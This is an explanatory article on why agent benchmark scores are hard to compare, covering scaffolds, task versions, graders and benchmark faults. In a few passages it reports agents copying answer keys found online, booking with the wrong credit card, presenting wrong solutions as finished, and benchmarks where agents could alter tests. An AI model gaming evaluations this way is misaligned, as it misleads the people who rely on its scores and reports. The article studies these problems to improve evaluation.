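# Comparing AI agents with benchmarks when their test or deployment conditions differ

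## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called the scaffold, that lets it use tools and act over several steps. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The scaffold gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Companies sell agents that fix code, answer customers and operate other software, and they publish benchmark scores to show how good these agents are.

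A benchmark is a set of tasks and a way to decide whether an agent has done them. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, accepts or rejects each run. The success rate is the share of runs accepted, and leaderboards usually rank agents by it. Two success rates are easy to compare if one tester gave both agents the same test under the same conditions. Often, though, one agent had more time, a newer version of the tasks or a more lenient grader, and these differences account for part of the gap between the scores.

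### One run, step by step

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") is a benchmark for customer-service agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page describes tasks in which a simulated customer has a request, such as rebooking a flight, and the agent must talk with the customer while using the airline's booking tools.

The run starts when the test harness, the software that hands tasks to agents and records the results, sets up a test environment. In this example, the environment is an imitation airline with a database of flights and reservations, plus a second language model that plays the customer. The customer writes that she needs a later flight. The scaffold combines her message with its standing instructions, the airline's rules and a list of available tools, then makes a model call, which means it sends the combined text to the agent's model.

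The model replies with either a sentence for the customer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command such as a flight search. The scaffold has to pick the tool call out of the reply, and this step alone can decide the result. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that write their tool calls as ordinary text. If such a model leaves a stray comma in the call, a strict scaffold records a failed call, while a lenient one repairs the same text and continues.

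Next the tool acts on the environment. A search doesn't change the database, but a booking change does, and every later step starts from the altered reservation, including any mistake in it. The scaffold adds the tool's answer to the history and calls the model again. This loop can go on for a long time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) in one run. Once the history is longer than the model can take in, the scaffold must drop or summarise parts of it, and it may drop something the model needs later.

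The run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens, hits an error, or refuses to continue. A grader then scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to distinguish the transcript, which is the record of the run, from the outcome. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Some graders check only the outcome, while others also read the transcript, for instance to judge whether the agent was polite or verified the customer's identity.

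Sources use different terms. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", the scaffold an "agent harness" and the test harness an "evaluation harness". Many writers say only "harness", without specifying which one they mean.

A question-and-answer test has far fewer components than an agent benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, needs only a prompt template, the question and four possible answers. The model answers once, and a short program extracts the letter it chose. There is no environment that could break or change over time, and the model's output doesn't affect what it sees next. The research organisation Epoch AI ran one open model on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance with so few questions. The company hosting the model can still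 spoil a result by cutting answers short or returning errors, but a tester who notices this can repeat the question.

### Four benchmarks that recur

**SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the repair. It passes if its change satisfies hidden tests that failed before, without breaking tests that already passed. OpenAI published this selection in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models trained on some of the solutions.

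**SWE-bench Pro** follows the same plan with longer and more realistic changes, and has 731 public tasks. The best score on these rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the company's earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified.

**Terminal-Bench** tests work at a computer's command line, such as building the Linux operating system's kernel from source. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) and a test script. The version matters a great deal because the set of tasks has changed several times. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 80 tasks in version 1.0 of May 2025, 89 harder ones in 2.0, a new set of 74 in 3.0 of July 2026, and 66 in 4.0 a month later. The coding index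 on Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now uses version 4.1, which also has 66 tasks.

The *𝜏-Bench leaderboard*, run by the company Sierra, says **τ-bench** aims to test whether an agent can manage a realistic conversation, keep to its rules and solve the problem. τ²-bench came out in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to the release list of Barres, a researcher on the project. τ³-bench added knowledge retrieval and spoken conversation, and it corrected tasks. The corrections were needed because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their wording or grading.

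### The score as a function of four things

S(m, c, e, j) denotes the success rate an agent would average over very many runs, where m is the model, c is the scaffold, e is the test conditions, and j is the grader. The scaffold includes settings such as how long the model may reason, so an agent is the pair of m and c. The test conditions are the tasks and their mix, the environment, the time and computing power allowed, and the real or simulated users. A published score is an estimate of S from a limited number of runs.

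Strictly speaking, grading is also one of the conditions, but it gets its own letter because a tester can regrade old runs with a new grader, whereas changing the environment means rerunning the agents. Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect this difference. New tasks or a new time limit change the first number, and testers must then rerun the agents. When the second number changes, they only need to regrade stored runs, and when the third changes, old results remain valid. So before comparing older results with one on version 4.1, testers must regrade a result on 4.0 and rerun an agent tested on 3.0.

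Now suppose that somebody publishes one score for agent 1 and another for agent 2, and that all four things differed. The gap between the scores is the sum of four parts:

| Part of the gap | What changes |
|---|---|
| S(m₁, c₁, e₁, j₁) − S(m₂, c₁, e₁, j₁) | the model |
| S(m₂, c₁, e₁, j₁) − S(m₂, c₂, e₁, j₁) | the scaffold |
| S(m₂, c₂, e₁, j₁) − S(m₂, c₂, e₂, j₁) | the conditions |
| S(m₂, c₂, e₂, j₁) − S(m₂, c₂, e₂, j₂) | the grader |

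When the rows are added, the middle terms cancel, leaving the first score minus the last. Only those two scores have been measured. Nobody has run the combinations that would give the three scores in between, so the published gap cannot be divided into its parts, which Zhu and colleagues call an identification problem. If c, e and j were the same in both tests, the last three rows are zero and the gap is due to the model, but only in that scaffold. A model can do well in one scaffold and poorly in another, so the effect of the model may have a different size, or even the opposite sign, elsewhere.

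Published tables often give m and little else. A typical one from R&D World (2026) compares five models but names a scaffold in only one cell. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists the same model on the same version at 78.9%, give or take 2.5 points, with the Claude Code scaffold. Chance may account for some of the difference, but the R&D World table doesn't give enough information to trace the rest. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives more detail, listing the model, its effort setting and its scaffold. For Terminal-Bench, Epoch AI lists each model only with the scaffold in which it scored best, so two neighbouring rows may differ in both m and c.

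Even with the same scaffold, an agent's score can change with e. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, and Snorkel AI reports 44.5% for the same model and scaffold on version 4.0. Grok 4.5 instead fell from 17.8% on version 3.0 to 12.4% on version 4.0, but it ran in Cursor CLI for the first score and Grok Build for the second. Because c and e both changed, we can't tell from these two scores which of them caused the drop.

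### Three kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kapoor and colleagues searched the records of agents' runs and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and copied the correct answer. A grader that checks only the answer counts this as a success, so the score reflects skill at finding answer keys.

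A comparison has internal validity if the difference in scores comes from the thing being compared. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who nearly reported a large improvement in a new model, much of which disappeared after the engineer repaired a defect in the harness. The new model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid the defect. Both models had run on the same faulty harness, but the comparison was unfair because the defect did not affect them equally.

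External validity is whether a result holds outside the test, in another setting or in real use. In some of the runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. This harms no one in a simulated airline, and they note that current tests rarely detect or penalise such actions. An airline that used the same agent with real customers would charge the wrong accounts, even if the agent had a high success rate on the benchmark.

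Tightly controlling the test environment makes the cause of a difference in scores clearer, but it may also make the test less like the place where someone will use the agent. Zhu and colleagues compare a good agent test to a wind tunnel, which doesn't try to reproduce a real flight but holds air speed and temperature fixed so that engineers can test the shape of a wing.

### Reproducible results and comparable results

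A result is reproducible if the same agent, tested again under the same conditions, gets the same score apart from chance. Two results are comparable if the difference between their scores is meaningful. Results can have either property without the other, though people often treat the two as one.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gives an example of the first. To check its setup for the benchmark, the center ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, and reproduced the numbers OpenAI had reported.

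Reproducing a score does not make it comparable with others. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own computers, and it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500. Even if each organisation reproduced its own score exactly, the two scores would still cover different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's scores from before and after the upgrade also come from different scaffolds.

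BrowseComp is a benchmark in which agents search the live web for facts that are hard to find. Zhu and colleagues cite a later project that saved copies of the pages and found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible, so nobody can now reproduce an old BrowseComp score exactly. The scores of two agents are still comparable if both search the web on the same day with the same tools and grader.

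### Two operators, two agents

An invented case illustrates much of the difficulty. Two telecom operators have each bought an agent that reads network alarms and logs, runs checks and names the cause of a fault. Operator A tests agent X on faults in its own network, and the grader accepts 82% of the runs. Operator B tests agent Y in its own network and gets 70.5%.

A third operator reads both results and wants to know which agent is better so that it can buy that one. In the notation above, the scores are S(m₁, c₁, e₁, j₁) = 0.82 and S(m₂, c₂, e₂, j₂) = 0.705, which puts Agent X ahead by 11.5 points. But the networks have different equipment and different kinds of faults, and each operator's own engineers decided what counts as a correct diagnosis. Both tests may be careful and perfectly reproducible, but neither operator has run the other's agent.

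## Deciding whether to compare models, scaffolds or whole products

How the third telecom operator should compare the two agents depends on what it plans to buy or build. If it will buy a finished product, it should compare the agents in the scaffolds they come with. If its engineers already have a scaffold and only need a model, it should compare the models in that scaffold rather than in the vendors'. If the engineers can build any scaffold, it should compare how well each model does in the scaffold that suits it best.

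All three comparisons hold the conditions e and the grader j fixed. They differ in what happens to c:

| Comparison | Difference in scores | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Models in one common scaffold c₀ | S(m₁, c₀, e, j) − S(m₂, c₀, e, j) | Which model to put into an existing scaffold |
| Models, each in its best scaffold | max over c of S(m₁, c, e, j) − max over c of S(m₂, c, e, j) | Which model to build a new agent around, or how much a model can do at most |
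| Products as sold | S(m₁, c₁, e, j) − S(m₂, c₂, e, j) | Which agent to buy |

A company whose contracts or data rules tie it to one model can compare scaffolds by calculating S(m, c₁, e, j) − S(m, c₂, e, j).

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the scaffolds they run in. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models in each of seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks, with partial credit for partly finished work. In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 68.7 points out of 100, 8.7 more than Kimi K3's 60.0. In OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, Kimi K3 led by 3 points, 67.3 to 64.3. In their best scaffolds, Codex for DeepSeek and OpenCode for Kimi, both models scored 69.5.

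Sometimes comparing models and comparing whole products give similar results. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard tests how well agents answer questions about a codebase. As products, GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 40.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 33.3. When both models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source scaffold, they scored 36.3 and 30. GPT-5.4 led by 7.5 points in the product comparison and 6.3 in the model comparison.

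Comparing models with the best scaffold for each is the hardest option, because nobody can try every scaffold. In practice, people use the best score found so far, which favors the model they have worked on longest. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how quickly that best score can change. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. About a week later, an outside researcher reported that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better with the same model. The team checked his results, corrected some grading errors and declared the benchmark solved.

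Epoch AI also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. The usual protection is to choose the scaffold on some tasks and measure the score on others. When Yao and colleagues did this, choosing a separate scaffold for each model instead of one for all raised the share of new tasks done completely by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. The average score, which includes partial credit, changed by no more than 0.14 points.

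### One scaffold for all models

The argument for testing models in a common scaffold is that only the model then varies. Zhu and colleagues propose making this the rule for comparing models. Each benchmark would keep its own instructions, tools and environment, but a shared framework would fix how the scaffold builds prompts, stores the history and reads tool calls. They recommend smolagents, an existing open-source scaffold, as the reference. The framework would have version numbers, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions.

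Their example of a difference that such a framework would remove is the prompt. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, gives the model a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only an output format. The smolagents prompt has about 2,000 words, with worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning. If two testers each use a different one of these prompts and both report "the model's tool-use score", readers will attribute the prompt's effect to the model.

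One objection is that a standard would discourage people from improving scaffolds. Zhu and colleagues reply that it would apply only when the question is about models. They compare this to reviewers testing graphics cards in the same computer, which doesn't stop manufacturers from building better computers. This seems right, as long as readers don't take the result for a ranking of products.

Another suggestion is to use a popular product such as Claude Code as the common scaffold. Zhu and colleagues object that the vendor built it around its own model, so a competitor's score would partly measure how well the competitor's model works in a scaffold designed for a different one. The Center for AI Safety avoids developers' own scaffolds for a similar reason. It runs every model in Terminus-2, which provides a command line and no specialised tools, for its comparisons on SWE-bench Pro.

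But a neutral scaffold may also suit one model better than another. The same design choice can affect models unequally, as when a defect in Anthropic's harness hurt one model more than another, so keeping each choice the same for every model isn't enough, though Zhu and colleagues argue that it is. In *Harness-Bench*, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source scaffold, while most other models did about equally well in both. If a tester had picked Goose as the common scaffold, even a perfectly controlled experiment would have led them to conclude that Qwen's model was very bad at office work.

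*SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex. Which scaffold did better depended on the model, so subtracting a fixed number of points for using Claude Code cannot make results from different scaffolds comparable.

One remedy is to use more than one common scaffold. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept comparisons that run all models in one disclosed scaffold or run every model in each of several scaffolds. The second design needs at least two models and two scaffolds, which makes four sets of runs. If the same model leads in both scaffolds, there is some evidence that it is better beyond a single scaffold. If the order changes, the answer depends on the scaffold.

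Testing the models in several scaffolds costs more, since each added scaffold means running all the models again. The evaluator also has to choose which scaffolds to include. Someone who already knows which scaffold they will use can test the models in that one alone.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask mainly for disclosure, whereas Zhu and colleagues ask for uniformity. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a card that lists details such as the tools, the limits, how the scaffold shortens a long history, when it retries and how it checks its output. Readers can see from the card that two scaffolds differed, but finding out how many points the difference was worth requires running the missing combinations of model and scaffold.

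Public leaderboards rarely include the same model in several scaffolds. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examines all 168 runs of the full SWE-bench Verified test in the benchmark's public repository and finds that 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. For these models, there is no direct way to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, however many tasks the agents attempted.

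### How far scores move when the scaffold changes

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that paired three models with each of τ-bench's four scaffolds. All 12 pairs were given the same 15 tasks from an online shop. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout, although it was also one of the models tested. The "tool-calling" scaffold uses the model's built-in format for tool calls, and "few-shot" adds worked examples. In "act", the model writes its actions as text, and in "react" it also writes out its reasoning before each action.

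| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score dropped by 0.267 from tool-calling to react, the largest shift for any model. It tied with Sonnet for first in act but came last in react. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have presented that scaffold's order as the ranking of the models.

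Fifteen tasks are very few, though. Each task is worth 0.067, so GPT-4o's drop amounts to four tasks. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling on six tasks, better with react on two, and equally well on seven. Eight tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about 29% of the time. When the researchers repeated the runs of Sonnet with tool-calling without changing anything, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, which is half the size of the largest scaffold effect. React was the worst scaffold for all three models, which makes a real effect more plausible, but the changes in ranking could easily be due to chance.

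Larger tests also show big shifts, but often with weaker control of the other conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 has two widely quoted scores on SWE-bench Pro. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists 45.9%, plus or minus 3.6 points, with the SWE-Agent scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare this with 55.4% in Claude Code and attribute the 9.5-point difference to the scaffold. However, Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported, and the aggregator AI Stats lists 52% for the same model, averaged over five attempts. Scale Labs did not produce both the 45.9% and the 55.4% under the same conditions, so the scaffold may account for only part of the gap.

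Even Scale Labs' own leaderboard mixes scaffolds. Its five highest-scoring models ran in mini-SWE-agent, but sixth-place Opus 4.5 ran in a different scaffold. The 0.2-point gap between Opus 4.5 and fifth-place Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore between results that differ in both model and scaffold.

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the largest single influence on the overall result. Kapoor and colleagues ran 14 models in two scaffolds on a 50-task sample of the same benchmark, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculated gaps of up to nearly 48 points between the two scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Those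 entries came from separate submissions, so other settings may have differed too.

Recent tests with stronger models often show smaller scaffold effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks, includes three models that were each run in three scaffolds. Across scaffolds, GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. But GLM and Kimi solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which leaves little room for a difference. On the 51 tasks that the benchmark classes as hard, Kimi solved 41 in one scaffold and 45 in another, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold. A scaffold effect that looks negligible on an easy test may be large on the tasks that some agents still fail.

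### Similar success rates, different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) suggests that scaffolds may differ more in other ways than in success rate. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, for a total of 300 runs. Each combination of model and scaffold had the same task texts, tests and 15-minute time limit.

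Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, and by 4 to 10 points between the two models in the same scaffold. The largest gap between scaffolds was between Goose at 38% and OpenCode at 46%, both running MiniMax's model, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. The paper gives two counts of solved tasks that differ by up to two out of 50 for the same agent, so the 8-point gap is approximate.

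The differences in token use were far larger. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens an agent used, including those in failed runs, by the number of tasks it solved. With Qwen's model, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, OpenHands-SDK about 841,000 and OpenCode about 1.15 million. OpenCode used roughly 40 times as many as Goose, and the ratio was about the same with MiniMax's model.

If this ratio is right, a buyer who looks only at success rates could pay many times too much for nearly the same work. But much of the ratio probably comes from a difference in how tokens were counted. Goose reports only a total, whereas for the other two scaffolds Vats and Golev added up prompt, completion and cached tokens. Their figures imply that Goose used about 13,500 tokens in an average run with Qwen's model, or 750 for each of 18 turns. That is very little if the scaffold sends its instructions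 and the growing history to the model every turn. Vats and Golev say that token accounting probably explains part of the gap, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

*Harness-Bench* includes both scaffolds and counts all tokens that pass through the model providers' interfaces. Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, a ratio of 1.3. Goose still cost slightly more, at an estimated 28 cents per task against 24. The tasks and models were different, but that seems unlikely to account for the difference between ratios of 1.3 and 40.

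The evidence is better for smaller differences in cost. In *Harness-Bench*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol cost 2.97 times as much to run in the scaffold Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and completed fewer tasks. A team at the research institute imec measured the cost of computing time instead of tokens. In its results, as reproduced by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks in Codex for $22.80 and 32 in Claude Code for $45.00.

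Scaffolds with equal success rates can also fail differently. In Vats and Golev's study, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands-SDK ended 14 of its 100 runs with a plausible but wrong solution, while the study classified none of the other two scaffolds' runs that way. For a buyer, a wrong answer that looks finished may be worse than an admitted failure, but both count as failures in the success rate.

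### Do scaffolds matter as much as models?

Besides asking for disclosure, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, and among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They reason that a model receives only the information the scaffold passes to it. If the scaffold drops an important error message or never checks the result, a better model has no direct way to make up for that.

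They tested this with three models in three scaffolds they had built themselves, running everything twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised old steps and retried failed calls. The full one added checks of the agent's own work and could return to an earlier state.

Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, depending on the model. Swapping models in the same scaffold changed scores by at most 5 points. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Kimi's lead was only half a point, so that change in ranking means little.

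The experiment shows that the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. But the ratio of 7.8 is weak evidence about agents in general, because it depends on which models and scaffolds were compared. The researchers chose models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. If they had tested three very unequal models in three similar scaffolds, the choice of model would have mattered more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal and that there is no standard way to sample scaffolds.

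*Harness-Bench* gives better evidence because it uses existing scaffolds and a wider range of models. Its current version tested each pairing of seven scaffolds and ten models once on every task. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were at least 10.9 points apart, so the model mattered more than the scaffold.

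But two of the ten models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, are small and scored well below the rest in most scaffolds. The other eight differ by 4.8 to 11.6 points within a scaffold, about as much as the scaffolds differ within a model. The choice of model usually decides the result when a weak model is compared with a strong one, but the scaffold can matter as much among the strongest few, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

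Other studies disagree on whether the scaffold or the model affects results more. In Zhang, Motaali and colleagues' τ-bench experiment, the scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in results and the model for 0.8%, but most of the rest came from differences between tasks, and the sample was tiny. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis, ALE-Claw, that found a larger spread across models than across scaffolds.

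Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve, because more capable models might manage their own history and recover from errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues dispute this, noting that developers have kept redesigning scaffolds and adding to them as models got better. That shows developers still find scaffolds worth working on, but it doesn't measure how much the choice between them matters. In *Harness-Bench*, the higher a model's average score, the less that score tended to vary across scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). However, the share of tasks done completely remained sensitive to the scaffold, varying by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study.

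Some pairs of model and scaffold score much higher or lower than adding a "model effect" to a "scaffold effect" would predict. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, therefore divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and the variation between repeated runs. A design with one run per pair, such as that of *Harness-Bench*, cannot cleanly separate the interaction from the variation between runs.

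### When the scaffold does the work

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark that Zhang and Motaali had helped to build. The model had almost no influence on the result, whereas it had at least some in the studies discussed so far. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects records from a simulated trade statistics service. The service spreads the records over several pages, repeats some of them, mixes in rows of totals and sometimes returns an error. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the remaining records.

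On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. Two open models, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, got identical scores on every version of a multi-page task.

The researchers found two causes. The scaffold itself retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result. The benchmark had made these steps difficult in order to test models. The model only filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run.

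The grader was also flawed in a separate way, because it checked the form of the submission and never compared the records with the correct ones. For instance, it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported. It also gave credit for logging a retry, even if the retry had recovered no data. When the researchers submitted invented records with a tidy report, the grader gave them 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report got 0.648.

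To see which fault mattered, they crossed two scaffolds with two graders. In the reduced scaffold, the model had to make all the decisions and submit the records itself. The new grader compared the submission with the true records and computed an F1 score. If P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of correct records that the agent submitted, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). It is 1 for a perfect set and 0 if nothing in it is right. Seven models ran five variants of one task in each scaffold, and both graders scored every run:

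| | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | All seven models at 0.987 | All seven models at 1.000 |
| Reduced scaffold | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

Replacing only the grader did not change the ranking. The new grader correctly gave all seven models' submissions perfect scores, because the same scaffold code had produced these byte-for-byte identical submissions.

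Replacing only the scaffold separated the models, but the original grader then ranked some of them incorrectly. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records. GPT-5 scored 0.768 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.948, although both submitted perfect data. With both the scaffold and the grader fixed, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and Llama and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.

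The researchers conclude from this that a score can be read as evidence about a model only if the scaffold leaves the model every decision that the benchmark claims to measure. If it doesn't, the benchmark's developers can either return the missing decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

To compare models, the scaffold must leave them a real choice, and that choice must affect the result. In an intermediate version of the scaffold, the model decided only whether to retry or skip a failed page. Three models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so the decision could not produce any difference between their scores.

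How much this matters depends on the comparison. A company buying a data-collection agent doesn't care whether the model or ordinary code removes the duplicates, and a scaffold that removes them reliably is a good reason to buy the agent. But the company would want to know that a script does the job almost as well, because then it wouldn't need the model. Running such a script is an easy check for any benchmark whose scaffold does a lot of the work. The faulty grader spoils all three comparisons, because a product that invents its records would get full marks too.

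The repaired version still doesn't solve the problem of finding a neutral scaffold, because the model must now write out the entire set of records in its final submission, which the original scaffold did for it. Llama fetched about 83% of the records in the intermediate scaffold but submitted an empty set in the reduced one, so its score of zero reflects trouble submitting data more than bad decisions about errors and duplicates. On a task with 750 records, the researchers calculated that output length limits alone capped F1 at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, and they left that task out of the ranking.

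## Checking the tasks and the grading before comparing

ComtradeBench's grader gave full marks to invented records, which is an extreme case of a common problem. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and used the faults they found to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, presented in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

The checklist rests on two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability that the developers want to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader accepts a run if and only if the agent succeeded:

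ability ⇔ success ⇔ acceptance

A capable agent may fail because the task is impossible, or an incapable one may succeed through a shortcut. The grader may also reject good work or accept bad work. A third part of the checklist covers what developers should report, such as margins of error and the score of a trivial agent that makes no real attempt.

Before comparing scores, an evaluator can turn these conditions into four checks:

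1. Can an agent solve each task with the ability in question, and only with it?
2. Does the grader accept all correct results and reject wrong ones?
3. Can an agent find the answer, or satisfy the grader, without doing the work?
4. Has the environment changed since the benchmark came out?

### Tasks that are too easy or impossible

An easy way to check the tasks is to run two scripted agents, one that submits a known correct solution to each task and should pass them all, and one that does nothing and should pass none.

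An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. In some of these tasks, the simulated customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that sends empty replies gets credit without reading the rules. An agent that often crashes or gives up early therefore loses fewer points than it should. The fault affects only 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench.

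The telecom operators in the invented case could run the same check. If 40% of the faults in Operator A's test are power failures, a program that always answers "power failure" scores 40%, which makes agent X's 82% less impressive.

τ-bench also has tasks that are too hard to pass. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the answer key broke the airline's own rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers scored 13 agents by how reliably they completed a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones, which means that the agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty half.

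The search for errors, though, could find only tasks that were unfairly hard, and not tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. It started from tasks that nearly all agents failed, and its automated part was instructed to skip successful runs.

### Graders that accept wrong work or reject correct work

Each type of grader has its own weaknesses. One that searches for a phrase may accept an answer that lists every possibility. Software tests miss cases that their author didn't think of. A grader that compares the final database with a correct one may reject a different but equally good result. If a language model does the grading, somebody has to check its grades against human ones.

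Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven failed at least one check on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers measured the effects of some faults, including two in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped to develop:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as a correct refusal | An idle agent scores 38% |
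| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader also accepts a copy of the whole database as an answer | A trivial agent scores 40% |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can alter the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
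| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looked for traces of an attack without checking that it worked | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Agents could reach a target server directly | Scores 10 points too high |

These effects differ in kind. An agent could get the 100% on SWE-Lancer by cheating, but this doesn't show that any published score is wrong. The 31 points for KernelBench come from code that an AI system had actually written. In OSWorld, the 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the 28-point gain is best read as an upper limit, because the agent would have had to solve every broken task after repair to reach it.

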